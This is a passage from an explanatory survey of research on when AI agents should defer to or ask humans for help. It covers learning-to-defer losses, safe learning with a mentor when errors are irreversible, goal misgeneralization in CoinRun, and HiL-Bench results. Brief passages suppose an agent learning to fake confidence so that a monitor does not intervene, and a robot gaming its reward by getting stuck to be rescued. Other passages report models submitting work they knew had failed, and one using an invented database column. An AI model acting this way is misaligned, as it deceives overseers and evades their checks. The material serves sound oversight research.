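Mozannar and colleagues prove that their loss has realizable consistency, meaning that if some classifier and rejector of the permitted kind make no errors together, minimising the loss finds such a pair. They also prove that, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding a linear pair with an error rate even slightly below 50%, even when a perfect linear pair exists. These results are compatible because the first applies only at the loss's minimum, which ordinary training may not reach. On noisy artificial data where the lowest possible error was 7.5%, an exact but slow solver had an error of 11.2%, compared with 17.8% for the new loss and 21.4% for the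 best earlier method.

They could not establish whether the new loss was also consistent in the original sense. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that it is. They also found a related loss that keeps both guarantees when the penalty for deferring varies from case to case, which matters for oversight because some interruptions are worse than others. The practical gains are modest so far. On three real datasets, their best losses beat the 2020 one by about half a percentage point, which is roughly how much results vary between training runs.

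### Several experts, and what each one gets to see

An agent with a question about invoices should ask the finance department, if it is available, rather than the administrator. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extend the theory to several experts, each with a cost that depends on the input and the right answer. The system can answer by itself or choose an expert. They analyze both systems that learn to answer and defer at the same time and systems that add deferral to an already trained predictor. The second kind is closer to an agent built on an existing language model.

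With one expert, a logarithmic loss is enough for realizable consistency, but the proof for two or more requires a loss that stays bounded as the probability of a good option approaches zero. Mao and colleagues identify such a loss that has both kinds of consistency when the system learns to predict and to defer at the same time. When the predictor is already trained, they prove the guarantees for a choice between two experts, and for more under additional assumptions.

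Even the right expert can give the wrong answer if the request leaves out an important fact, such as a failed backup. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses both an expert and what information, if any, to buy for that expert. For each expert, the best policy finds the option with the lowest sum of expected error and information price, including the option of buying nothing. It then picks the expert with the lowest sum. An expert who would do badly unaided may therefore become the best choice once the system buys the relevant file.

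A natural way to train this is to multiply a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the information, but the combined loss can favor the wrong expert. Suppose the first expert has a penalty of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while the second has a penalty of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. But with exponential losses, the combined loss scores each expert at twice the square root of the product of the two penalties, and the lowest score wins. The first expert scores 0.60 and the second scores 0.40, so the second is chosen. The first expert loses because its score includes the 0.90 penalty for an option that nobody would have used.

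Montreuil and colleagues avoid this by estimating each option's error separately. They take one expert without advice as a reference, then estimate how often each option is wrong when the reference is right and when the reference is wrong. If the reference is wrong 20% of the time, and an option is wrong in 10% of the cases the reference gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong, the option's error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. The system then adds the fees, which the method assumes are known.

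The experts in the experiments were all machine-learning models. On a fact-checking task, where the advice was retrieved text, the average cost per decision was 0.576, against 0.584 for a standard consistent loss. On fraud detection it was 0.253 against 0.258. The formulation seems more valuable than these small improvements, because it treats what the reviewer sees as part of the decision to ask.

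### Holding missed requests at a chosen rate

An agent usually asks a helper for something it can use in its own work, such as a missing fact, and then continues the task itself. It also has no record of how the helper would have done on past cases. It can find out whether help would make a difference only by asking for it.

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, add a layer around an existing agent to decide when it should seek support. Support counts as helpful if it materially improves the output, for example by turning a wrong diagnosis into a right one. The missed-support error is the share of those helpful cases in which the agent acted alone. An operator sets a limit on this error, and the layer is designed to request support as rarely as possible within that limit.

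They prove that the best policy asks when the probability that support would help exceeds a threshold. This probability is different from the agent's doubt about its answer. The agent may be very unsure about the acquired customer's account, but asking the administrator is still unlikely to help. Since nobody knows the probability in advance, the layer works with an estimated score and adjusts the threshold as it goes:

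1. The agent drafts an output, and the layer scores how likely support is to improve it.
2. If the score reaches the threshold, the agent asks. If not, it still asks with a small fixed probability.
3. After a request, the layer compares the outputs with and without support.
4. If support helped, the threshold moves. It falls if the request was a random one and rises slightly if the score had already called for it.

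With a target of 10%, a 5% chance of a random request and a step size of 0.01, a helpful random request lowers the threshold by 0.17, while a helpful request above the threshold raises it by only 0.001. The first change is much larger because each helpful random request stands for about twenty similar cases, about nineteen of which the agent handled alone.

The missed-support error is guaranteed to approach the target however poor the score is and whatever order the cases come in, but a poor score leads to more needless requests. The worst-case bound tightens slowly. With the settings above and 95% confidence, it is too loose to be useful after 1,000 cases in which support would have helped, and after 100,000 such cases it still allows an error about 9 percentage points above the target. In the experiments, the error settled near the target within each run.

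Kiyani and colleagues tested three language models on medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household planning and mathematics. No person provided the help, which came from a stronger model in mathematics and from information in the dataset or database queries in the other tasks. The researchers first let each model decide when to ask and measured its missed-support error, then set the layer's target to that error. Using scores learned from a representation of the input led to fewer requests than letting the model decide, in all 12 combinations of model and task. Using the model's own confidence as the score was unreliable and sometimes led to far more requests.

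The limit is on the number of misses, not their severity, so a deleted invoice counts the same as a misspelled name. The layer also learns about misses by letting most of them happen, so irreversible errors need a different kind of guarantee.

### Handing over partway through

An agent may begin a task confidently and get lost halfway. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats the timing of a request for help as an optimal stopping problem, which involves deciding after each new piece of evidence whether to continue or stop. The agent is a small language model and the helper is a larger one, not a person. As the small model writes, a separate estimator updates its estimate of the chance that the finished answer will be right, using signals such as how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words.

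Let L be the cost of a wrong answer, γ the cost of handing over, q the helper's success rate and κ the cost of each further step. If the only alternative is to finish alone, the model should hand over at step t of T when

B < q - γ/L + (T - t)κ/L.

The model therefore hands over more readily when the helper is reliable, when errors are more serious, or when much of the work remains. But the formula leaves out the value of waiting for more evidence. In a simulation where the small model was right 60% of the time and the helper 90%, the threshold at the first of 40 steps was 0.828, and the simple rule handed over 62% of tasks after one step. A policy that accounted for future evidence kept its threshold below 0.1 until the last step. It handed over 40% of tasks, compared with 68% for the simple rule, and raised accuracy from 93.4% to 96.0%.

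All this relies on B, and Shaikh proves that, at the threshold given by the formula, using an estimate adds a loss of at most L times the average gap between the estimate and the true probability given the same signals. If the loss from a wrong answer is 100 and the estimate is off by 5 percentage points on average, the added loss is at most 5 per decision on average. Calibration in the ordinary sense is necessary but not enough. An estimator that always outputs 60% is perfectly calibrated for a model that is right 60% of the time, but it is useless for deciding when to ask.

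The worst failures are wrong answers that look confident. Shaikh gave a growing share of the simulated failures the same signals as successes. As that share rose to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, yet the agent handed decisions to a person less often, 37% of the time instead of 47%.

A test on 257 programming tasks used a simpler version with one fixed threshold. The small model solved 62.3% of the tasks alone and the larger one 80.9%. When the small model handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through, the pair solved 74.7%. Together they generated slightly fewer tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) than the small model did alone, though counting both models' tokens equally understates the computation the larger one uses. The larger model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the small model failed, so no policy for asking could have led to a solution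 for those 43.

### Learning the moment from results

In *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026), a controller called ARIA decides at fixed points in a task whether an agent running on a cheaper model should consult a stronger one. ARIA ignores the agent's confidence and uses only how far the task has progressed, whether the latest output contains an error signal, and whether the agent has already had advice, which together give 24 possible situations. It learns the value of consulting in each situation from completed tasks, scoring 1 for success and subtracting a fixed amount for each consultation.

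On 50 software repair tasks, the cheaper model succeeded 18% of the time alone and the stronger model 62%. With ARIA, the cheaper model reached 48%, using 2.8 consultations per task. With 2.5 consultations per task placed at random, it reached 28%, so most of ARIA's gain over the cheaper model alone came from timing. On more varied computer tasks, ARIA beat random placement by only 4 points, and a simple rule of consulting at the start, at the end and when stuck did as well as ARIA.

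When Sowietzki and colleagues let the coordinating language model decide when to consult, it consulted only 0.4 times per repair task, and 77% of those consultations came in the last third of the work. The models that Kiyani and colleagues tested, by contrast, asked more often than they needed to. Telling an agent to ask more or less often would probably not fix either problem, since both groups improved results by changing when the models asked.

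A model can ignore advice even when it comes at the right time. In 58% of the repair tasks that failed under ARIA, the main cause was that the cheaper model ignored advice it had received. An agent may also ignore a reviewer's answer, and a loss that measures only whether the agent asked at the right time would not penalize this.

### A robot that asks people

Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) tested a learned policy with human helpers in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*. Their robot explores unfamiliar ground, and when it gets stuck, a remote operator can place a waypoint for it to follow. The policy learns when to alert the operator, and it also learns to predict how much progress the robot will make on its own and how much it will make if the operator steps in. The distinction matters here, as it does in learning to defer, because the operator may be unable to help a stuck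 robot.

The training data came from 134 simulated missions, with simulated operators modelled on 27 real ones. In later simulations with novice operators, the robot explored 217 square metres under the full policy, compared with 199 under a version without the two predictions and 190 under fixed rules such as "alert after 12 seconds without moving". The robot might have freed itself after an alert even without help, so Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 situations with and without help. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help.

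Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot outdoors in three ten-minute sessions, while also checking photographs of objects it had found.

| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Area explored (m²)** | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| **Alerts per session** | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| **Alerts that led to help and progress** | – | 47% | 63% |
| **Reported workload (lower is better)** | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

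The learned policy sent fewer alerts, and more of them were useful, so it reduced needless requests without an obvious increase in missed ones. Operators reported a lower workload than with no alerts, apparently because they no longer had to watch the robot constantly. Their trust in the robot did not differ significantly between sessions. Most participants were novices, and the study does not show how the policy would work over a full shift.

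The reward has a weakness like the one that Soares and colleagues found in rewards for correction. The robot gets 1 point for a step in which it makes progress alone, but between 6 and 11 points when an alert leads to help and then progress. In principle, it could score higher by getting stuck and being rescued than by making progress alone. Jiang and colleagues report no such behaviour. Their training method may have helped to prevent it, since the policy learned from recorded missions and the method discouraged actions that were rare in the recordings. A robot that kept learning from live operators would have more opportunity to learn this behaviour.

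### What the framework takes for granted

Every method here needs someone to set a penalty for errors, requests or both, or to choose an acceptable rate of misses. The choice has large effects. When Sowietzki and colleagues raised the penalty setting from 0.10 to 0.50, consultations fell from 2.8 to 1.6 per repair task and success fell from 48% to 29%. But nobody can say in advance how much harm it would do to lose 310 unpaid invoices or to interrupt the administrator during a server failure.

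Learning to defer also requires a correct answer that is independent of the expert's. This requirement fits requests for clarification or review better than requests for permission. If finance has the authority to decide whether to keep the invoices, its answer is correct by definition, and a rule with no penalty for asking would send finance every such decision.

The framework also assumes a cooperative learner, whose scores and signals reflect how likely it is to be right. In learning to defer, the output for deferring is trained only to lower the system's error. But an agent trained to finish tasks without interruptions might learn to produce signals of confidence that keep an estimator like Shaikh's from intervening. Kiyani and colleagues and Sowietzki and colleagues don't change the agent's training, which removes this pressure unless someone trains the agent against the layer that monitors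 it.

Finally, the theory treats the expert as a fixed function from inputs to answers. Mozannar and colleagues allow a cap on the share of cases that go to a person, but they keep the person's accuracy constant up to the cap, which leaves out approval fatigue. Suppose an administrator is 95% accurate before any requests, and each request lowers their accuracy on all of that day's requests by 0.3 percentage points. The agent is 60% sure of every decision. Sending n requests then produces n × (0.35 - 0.003n) more correct decisions, on average, than the agent would make alone. This gain peaks at about ten decisions, with about 58 requests. But an agent that compares the two accuracies one decision at a time keeps deferring as long as the administrator is more accurate. It stops at about 117 requests, when the administrator is no more accurate than the agent and the total gain has fallen to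 zero.

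## Asking before a mistake that cannot be undone

Reinforcement learning finds good actions by trying them, and it can tolerate bad ones if better actions later make up for them. Researchers who prove guarantees for such learning usually make mistakes recoverable by limiting how bad any single step can be, returning the agent to its starting point after each attempt, or assuming that it can always get back to where it was. The layer that Kiyani and colleagues built also relies on errors being recoverable, but a database agent that deletes 310 invoices can't restore them without a backup.

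Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, examine what an agent can do when some errors are irreversible. They point out that an agent can't reliably avoid such errors if it learns only by trial and error, because an untried action could turn out very well or disastrously and the agent can't predict which. It therefore needs information from someone who already knows how the action would turn out.

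### Multiplying the chances of survival

In one model, the agent faces a new situation in each round and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff for each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, in that round, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of getting through every round without a catastrophe.

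Multiplying an agent's payoffs penalizes small risks much more than adding them does. Suppose the payoff in each round is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 in each of 1,000 rounds scores 999 out of 1,000 if the payoffs are added, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe in all 1,000 rounds is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. To raise that chance to 99%, it must keep the average risk to about 1 in 100,000 per round. A single payoff of 0 takes one point off the sum but reduces the product to zero.

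Regret measures how much worse the agent does than the mentor would have done:

R = ∏ μₜ(xₜ, m(xₜ)) - ∏ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ).

In round t, xₜ is the situation, m(xₜ) is the mentor's action, yₜ is the agent's action, and μₜ gives the payoff. The symbol ∏ means multiplying over all rounds. If the mentor would avoid an irreversible mistake in every round with probability 99%, and the agent does so with probability 95%, the regret is 0.04. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

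The agent never observes the payoffs, because people can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. It can apply those answers elsewhere only if similar situations call for similar actions, an assumption Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Under this assumption, if the agent in situation x copies what the mentor did in situation x′, its payoff differs from the payoff of the mentor's own choice in x by at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′.

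### When occasional questions are not enough

Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, if an agent's rate of asking approaches zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, though the mentor would never cause a catastrophe. Unless the agent keeps asking at a steady rate, it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

The proof uses a mentor whose choices follow no pattern. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 describes each situation, and that range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk of catastrophe. Knowing the safe action in one section gives no clue about the next. With L = 1, the wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Over a million rounds, an agent that asks 1,000 times learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. It guesses in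 the others, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000. Asking 10,000 times could solve this case, but the theorem allows the number of sections to grow with the number of rounds and remain larger than the number of requests.

Real reviewers are usually more predictable. Plaut and colleagues obtain a positive result when the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which every possible combination of answers matches some policy in the class. For example, the class of policies "delete accounts unused for more than k years" has a VC dimension of 1, because no such policy deletes an account unused for two years but keeps one unused for four.

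If the class has finite VC dimension and the situations are not too concentrated, some algorithm makes both the regret and the rate of asking approach zero. The same holds for arbitrary sequences of situations if the class meets a stricter standard of simplicity. Ordinary online learning, where mistakes are recoverable, succeeds under these same conditions. The problem therefore remains learnable when mistakes are irreversible, provided the agent has local generalization and a mentor to ask.

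### The familiarity rule

The algorithm acts when its proposed action is familiar and asks otherwise. In outline:

1. The agent keeps a set of candidate rules for what the mentor would do, each with a weight. It picks one at random, favouring heavier weights, and this rule proposes an action.
2. The agent searches its memory for the most similar situation in which the mentor took that same action.
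3. If the distance is above a threshold, or there is no such situation, the agent asks, follows the answer and stores it.
4. If the distance is below the threshold, the agent takes the proposed action.
5. In a small random share of rounds, the agent asks anyway and lowers the weight of every rule that would have given a different answer.

The search in step 2 covers only cases with the same action, because a nearby case with a different action is no evidence that the proposed one is safe. If the administrator has approved deleting an account with no invoices that has been unused for four years, the agent can delete a similar account that has been unused for slightly longer. An account with unpaid invoices may closely resemble one that the administrator chose to archive, but that does not support deleting it.

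Adjusting the weights limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the familiarity test limits how much each one adds to the risk of catastrophe. With a threshold of r, each mistake adds at most L × r. If L is 1, r is 0.00001 and the agent makes 200 mistakes, the total added risk is at most 0.2%. Learning to defer compares the agent's accuracy with the expert's on each decision, whereas this rule controls the total risk over the whole sequence. It also doesn't require anyone to assign a value to a lost invoice, because the agent never uses the payoffs.

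Total regret can approach zero as the number of rounds grows, even though risk only accumulates, because the agent sets its threshold according to how long it expects to operate. An agent that expects to operate longer is stricter from the first round about what counts as familiar.

A stricter threshold makes the agent ask more often, and the increase is much steeper when more features describe a situation. Halving the threshold can double the number of cases the agent must ask about if there is one feature, but multiply it by 1,024 if there are ten. The guarantee also depends on the mentor, because an agent that does nearly as well as a careless administrator will still lose invoices. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the agent.

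### Getting the job done as well

An agent could avoid catastrophe by achieving very little. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents that must also earn a high reward when their actions have permanent effects and nobody resets them after a failure.

A problem called "Heaven or Hell" illustrates the difficulty. One action leads to a state with high reward forever, and the other to a state with low reward forever. Some earlier definitions of regret compare the agent with a better policy only in the states the agent actually reaches. By that standard, an agent in Hell has no further regret, because every action there is equally bad. The 2025 paper instead compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and follows their own path. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the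 agent's regret grows with every step.

The proof has three stages. The first takes a standard learning algorithm that receives the right answer in every round and adapts it to receive answers only when it requests them. The second adds the familiarity rule, which turns an algorithm that works when errors are recoverable into one that avoids catastrophe. The third shows that any algorithm with this guarantee against catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, without further changes. Since the agent never sees its payoffs, the guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, including ones that track whether the agent drifts into worse states than the mentor would reach. If the guarantee limits the added risk to 0.1% over 10,000 steps, and each step can earn at most 1 point, the agent falls behind the mentor by at most about 10 points.

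Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first proof that an agent can earn high reward while becoming self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded world with irreversible errors and no resets. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. With ten features, the bound on the number of requests grows as T to the power of 21/22, where T is the number of steps. Ignoring constants, the share of steps with a request would fall to 1% only after 10⁴⁴ steps. An initial set of recorded examples could reduce this greatly. The agent must also measure the distance between situations perfectly, which is a harder requirement to meet because it amounts to detecting unfamiliar situations perfectly.

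Sometimes nobody is available to ask. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider an agent that can either follow an existing policy or do nothing, which is always safe. The policy works well in familiar situations, but its losses elsewhere can be arbitrarily large. They prove that an agent that always acts in the first round, however unfamiliar the situation, can have infinite expected regret. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, a cautious agent can't safely find out where acting would help, because when it does nothing, it doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted. Asking a mentor provides that information as well as a safe action.

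### An agent that asked at the wrong wall

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether practical measures of unfamiliarity would make an agent ask for help in time. The agent played CoinRun, a video game in which it runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the far right. In the test levels it could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it and carried on to the right-hand wall. This failure is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not elsewhere.

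The mentor was a second agent, trained on the test levels, that chose the first agent's next move whenever the first agent asked. Trinh and colleagues compared seven triggers for asking. Five used the agent's uncertainty about its next move, such as a low probability for its preferred move or probabilities spread evenly over many moves. The other two used an anomaly detector, a program that learns what normal training data look like and flags departures from them. One version used the raw game image, and the other used the agent's internal features, the numbers its neural network computes from the image. Each trigger had a threshold based on its readings in training, and the researchers ran 1,000 test levels at each setting.

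Asking for help improved results with every trigger, even when the agent asked rarely. But with the five uncertainty triggers, the agent mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall and finding no coin. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of the level, even though the coin's position was what had changed. In CoinRun the mentor could still guide the agent back, but guidance would come too late for an agent that asks only after deleting the invoices.

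Asking at random moments beat all five uncertainty triggers and did about as well as the anomaly detectors. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests did well because they came throughout the level, so the mentor could often step in before the agent passed the coin. The detector that used internal features also triggered requests throughout the level, but these requests were unrelated to the coin's appearance.

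To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers directly on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask. The first received the raw image and called the mentor 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second received only the agent's internal features and called the mentor 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were. Both controllers far outperformed every other method, including the mentor playing alone, which shows that much better timing was possible.

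Several quite different triggers failed to respond to the same visible change, probably because the agent's internal features did not represent the coin. In training, running to the right always led to the coin, so the agent could earn full reward without distinguishing the coin from the background. The evidence is indirect, since the researchers used a controller's behaviour to infer what the features lacked, and it comes from one game and one training method.

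### Handing over control and taking it back

Some of the same researchers followed this up on a larger scale in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), comparing 23 methods across 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. The agent could hand control to an expert and later take it back. Unlike in the CoinRun experiment, each step under the expert's control lowered the score. The researchers tested a range of these penalties. The agent had never trained with the expert and faced unfamiliar versions of its tasks.

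No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and asking at random with a well-chosen probability again did surprisingly well. Better rules for choosing thresholds would not have helped much, since results barely changed in most environments when Danesh and colleagues set the thresholds using the real test conditions. When they instead trained a flexible controller on the test conditions, results improved substantially in 10 environments. In 15 environments, such controllers did better with raw observations than with only the agent's internal features or action probabilities, as in CoinRun.

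A model's internal signals can still be useful if a classifier is trained to interpret them. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) trained a small classifier to decide when a robot arm should ask for help, based on the uncertainty of the model controlling it. One version learned from human labels showing whether the robot needed help at each step of past runs, and the other learned only from whether each run had succeeded. In failed runs, the version trained on step-by-step labels first asked for help at step 5.6 on average, compared with step 7.9 for the other, and it often asked before the failure became irreversible. But it also asked more often in successful runs, at 4.7% of steps compared with 0.8%. Both versions became less reliable when objects or their positions changed, although classifiers trained on step-by-step labels transferred fairly well to a set of simulated tasks.

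*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) applies something close to the familiarity rule to a real two-armed robot. The system compares the camera images and the robot's next planned movements with a memory of successful examples. If the view is unfamiliar, or the plan differs too much from what worked in similar views, the system hands control to a human operator. The robot takes back control when its plans match the memory again. The researchers then retrained the robot on the parts the operator had controlled.

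The researchers tested this method of collecting extra training data on seven tasks, such as folding a towel and packing a box, and compared it with two other methods.

| | Average success | Extra human control per task |
|---|---|---|
| **Original robot** | 30.9% | – |
| **Ten more full demonstrations** | 56.0% | 466 seconds |
| **Operator decides when to take over** | 68.6% | 180 seconds |
| **System decides when to hand over** | 80.0% | 123 seconds |

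In a separate test, Tang and Zhi moved a box by 5 centimetres in ten runs and left it in place in ten others. The system handed over control in all ten runs with the moved box and in none of the others, whereas earlier methods made needless requests in eight or nine of the ten normal runs. But a handover counted as timely even if it came as late as three seconds after the robot missed its grasp, so the perfect score does not show that the system asked before the mistake.

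Another of their tests reproduced the CoinRun problem with a physical object. Tang and Zhi lowered the object the robot was meant to grasp but kept it looking similar on camera, and the robot reached for it and missed. The system handed over control in all ten runs, but only after it had failed repeatedly and worked through all the matching examples in its memory. Without that feature, it handed over in three runs out of ten. This delay is safe when a robot is trying to pick up a towel, but it is too long when a single failed attempt could do irreversible harm.

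### Differences the agent does not register

These failures show how much the theory's guarantees depend on the measure of distance. If two CoinRun levels differ only in where the coin is, and the agent's features ignore the coin, the distance between the levels is zero, even though the mentor would act differently in each. Local generalization then fails for every value of L, because L times zero is zero but the payoffs differ. The agent treats the new level as familiar, so it has no reason to ask.

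The same could happen with the invoices. Suppose none of the unused accounts in training had unpaid invoices. The agent could have learned to clean databases well without representing invoices. An account with a large unpaid bill would then look to it like the thousands of accounts it had safely deleted. Language-model agents may fail in a related way, since *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) found that they often don't notice when they lack information they need.

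Giving the agent more data does not solve this by itself. The raw CoinRun image contained the coin, but the anomaly detector that used the image barely outperformed the uncertainty triggers, perhaps because the coin took up few pixels compared with the scenery and monsters. The controller that used the same image well had trained on levels where the coin moved, so it had learned that the coin's position mattered. A designer often cannot provide such training for a danger nobody has thought of.

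A designer may still know which actions are irreversible, even without knowing what could make them wrong. The designer could then require the agent to ask before taking any of those actions, however familiar the situation seemed. With the backup down, the administrator would get a request for every batch of deletions, including many the agent could have handled alone, but would have a chance to save the 310 invoices.

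## Rewarding agents for asking the right questions

An agent that must ask before every irreversible step still makes its other decisions alone, and a mistake in one of those can also spoil the job. For example, it might archive 2,000 of the wrong accounts because it took "unused" to mean no logins when the administrator meant no purchases. Designers would like an agent to learn from experience which doubts to raise. The simplest reward is 1 point for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one, but this tends to teach the agent to guess rather than ask.

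### Why rewarding success teaches guessing

Suppose the database agent also loses 0.05 points for each question, because questions take time. One detail is missing from its instructions, and its best guess is right 80% of the time. If a person answers, asking earns 0.95 points, while guessing earns 0.80 on average. Enough training on tasks like this should teach the agent to ask.

In ordinary training tasks, by contrast, there may be nobody to answer, so an agent that asks still has to guess and averages 0.75. Many tasks also come with complete instructions. If 2 tasks in 100 lack a detail and the agent can't tell which, asking once in every task produces 0.4 more successes per 100 tasks but reduces the score by 5 points. An agent that trains on such tasks does better by never asking.

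The reward also doesn't depend on how the agent reached its result. A lucky guess and a well-placed question both score 1 if asking takes no time, and the guess scores more if it does. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) criticize the standard benchmarks for coding agents for this in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* Those benchmarks supply complete specifications and score only the result, so developers who aim for high scores have no reason to teach an agent to ask.

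### Tasks with planted gaps

Trinh and colleagues at the data company Scale AI released HiL-Bench in April 2026. It contains 300 tasks that an agent can hardly solve without asking questions. Half come from SWE-Bench Pro, where an agent fixes problems in real software projects, and half from BIRD, where it turns a plain-language question into a query in SQL, the standard database language. Trained annotators added three to five information gaps to each task, 1,131 in total.

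| Type of gap | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Missing information** | 42% | A question asks about "quick pit stops" but gives no time limit |
| **Ambiguous request** | 36% | "Countries in the Middle East" could mean several different lists |
| **Contradictory information** | 22% | A question about northern California schools names southern ones |

Each gap has one exact answer, which appears only in a hidden answer key. The annotators rejected gaps that an experienced developer could fill with a common default, such as three retries after a failed connection. They also tested every task. The reference models had to fail at least 95% of the time when they couldn't ask, and at least one had to succeed close to 90% of the time when given all the answers in advance. So when an agent can ask but still fails, it is usually because it didn't get the answers.

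Most of the gaps become visible only during the work, as the unpaid invoices did. To confirm this, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the instructions for the database tasks and let it ask questions without inspecting the database. It found 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could inspect the database.

A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, plays the human's role. It compares each of the agent's questions with the answer key and returns either the exact answer or "irrelevant question". A question that is too broad counts as irrelevant, and one that covers two gaps gets the answer to only one. Trinh and colleagues compared the model's decisions with those of human annotators. When the model accepted a question, the annotators agreed 97% of the time, and it accepted 91% of the questions they considered relevant.

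### Scoring the questions

Ask-F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that were relevant, and recall is the share of the gaps that it resolved. The score is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but only four of the 50 questions were relevant, so its precision is 8%. Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or about 14.5%. An ordinary average of precision and recall would be 44%, which would make asking so many irrelevant questions look tolerable. An agent that resolved the same four gaps with five questions would score 80%, and one that asked a single relevant question and guessed at the other four gaps would score 33%.

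If each relevant question resolves a different gap, the formula reduces to 2h / (n + k), where h is the number of relevant questions, n the total number of questions and k the number of gaps. The 50-question agent scores 8/55.

Trinh and colleagues tested four leading models of early 2026. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| | Database: solved with full information | Database: solved by asking | Database: Ask-F1 | Software: solved with full information | Software: solved by asking | Software: Ask-F1 |
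|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.3-Codex** | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

The success rates fall so far partly because an agent has to resolve every gap in a task. If it has a 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it resolves all four only 14% of the time. The benchmark therefore exaggerates how often a missed question would ruin ordinary work, where many gaps are minor. Still, these models seldom got all the information they needed, even though someone was always available to provide it.

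### How the models failed

The models missed gaps in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex asked roughly one question per database task and resolved 14% of the gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions and resolved 59%, but only 36% of its questions were relevant because many were too broad.

Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failed attempts. The GPT models mostly reasoned from false assumptions that they never questioned. In one case, the documentation stated that a column called "economic_resilience" did not exist in the database, but GPT-5.4 used that column to find places with stable economic conditions. In another, it had to find mentorship badges but searched for any badge, and this easier task left no uncertainty for it to ask about.

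Claude Opus 4.6 more often noticed that something was wrong. *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a summary for a general audience, reports that in 45% of the model's "alignment failures", where it pursued the wrong goal or invented information, it recognized that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. In the clearest database cases, it reasoned that the task was impossible and then submitted an empty result.

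The 45% comes from only 20 attempts, all in the condition where the model had no way to ask. It could still have reported the problem in its answer, but the figure doesn't show it ignoring a person who could help. More tellingly, in 8 of 20 attempts where the model could ask, it still submitted work despite clear evidence of failure. Better calibration would not fix this, because the model already doubted its work and did not act on that doubt.

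Newer models do much better. By early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the public leaderboard of *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. These are apparently success rates over three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% on the leaderboard but scored 24% across both kinds of task in the paper, so the test conditions have probably changed. Even so, the best models solve about twice as many tasks as Opus 4.6, and nearly as many as the spring models solved when given full information.

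The leaderboard ranks models by a single score, which doesn't show how many questions each one asked. A model could have doubled its success rate by asking better questions or by asking far more of them. Two thirds of the tasks are public, so developers may have trained on them or on similar ones.

### Training on questions instead of success

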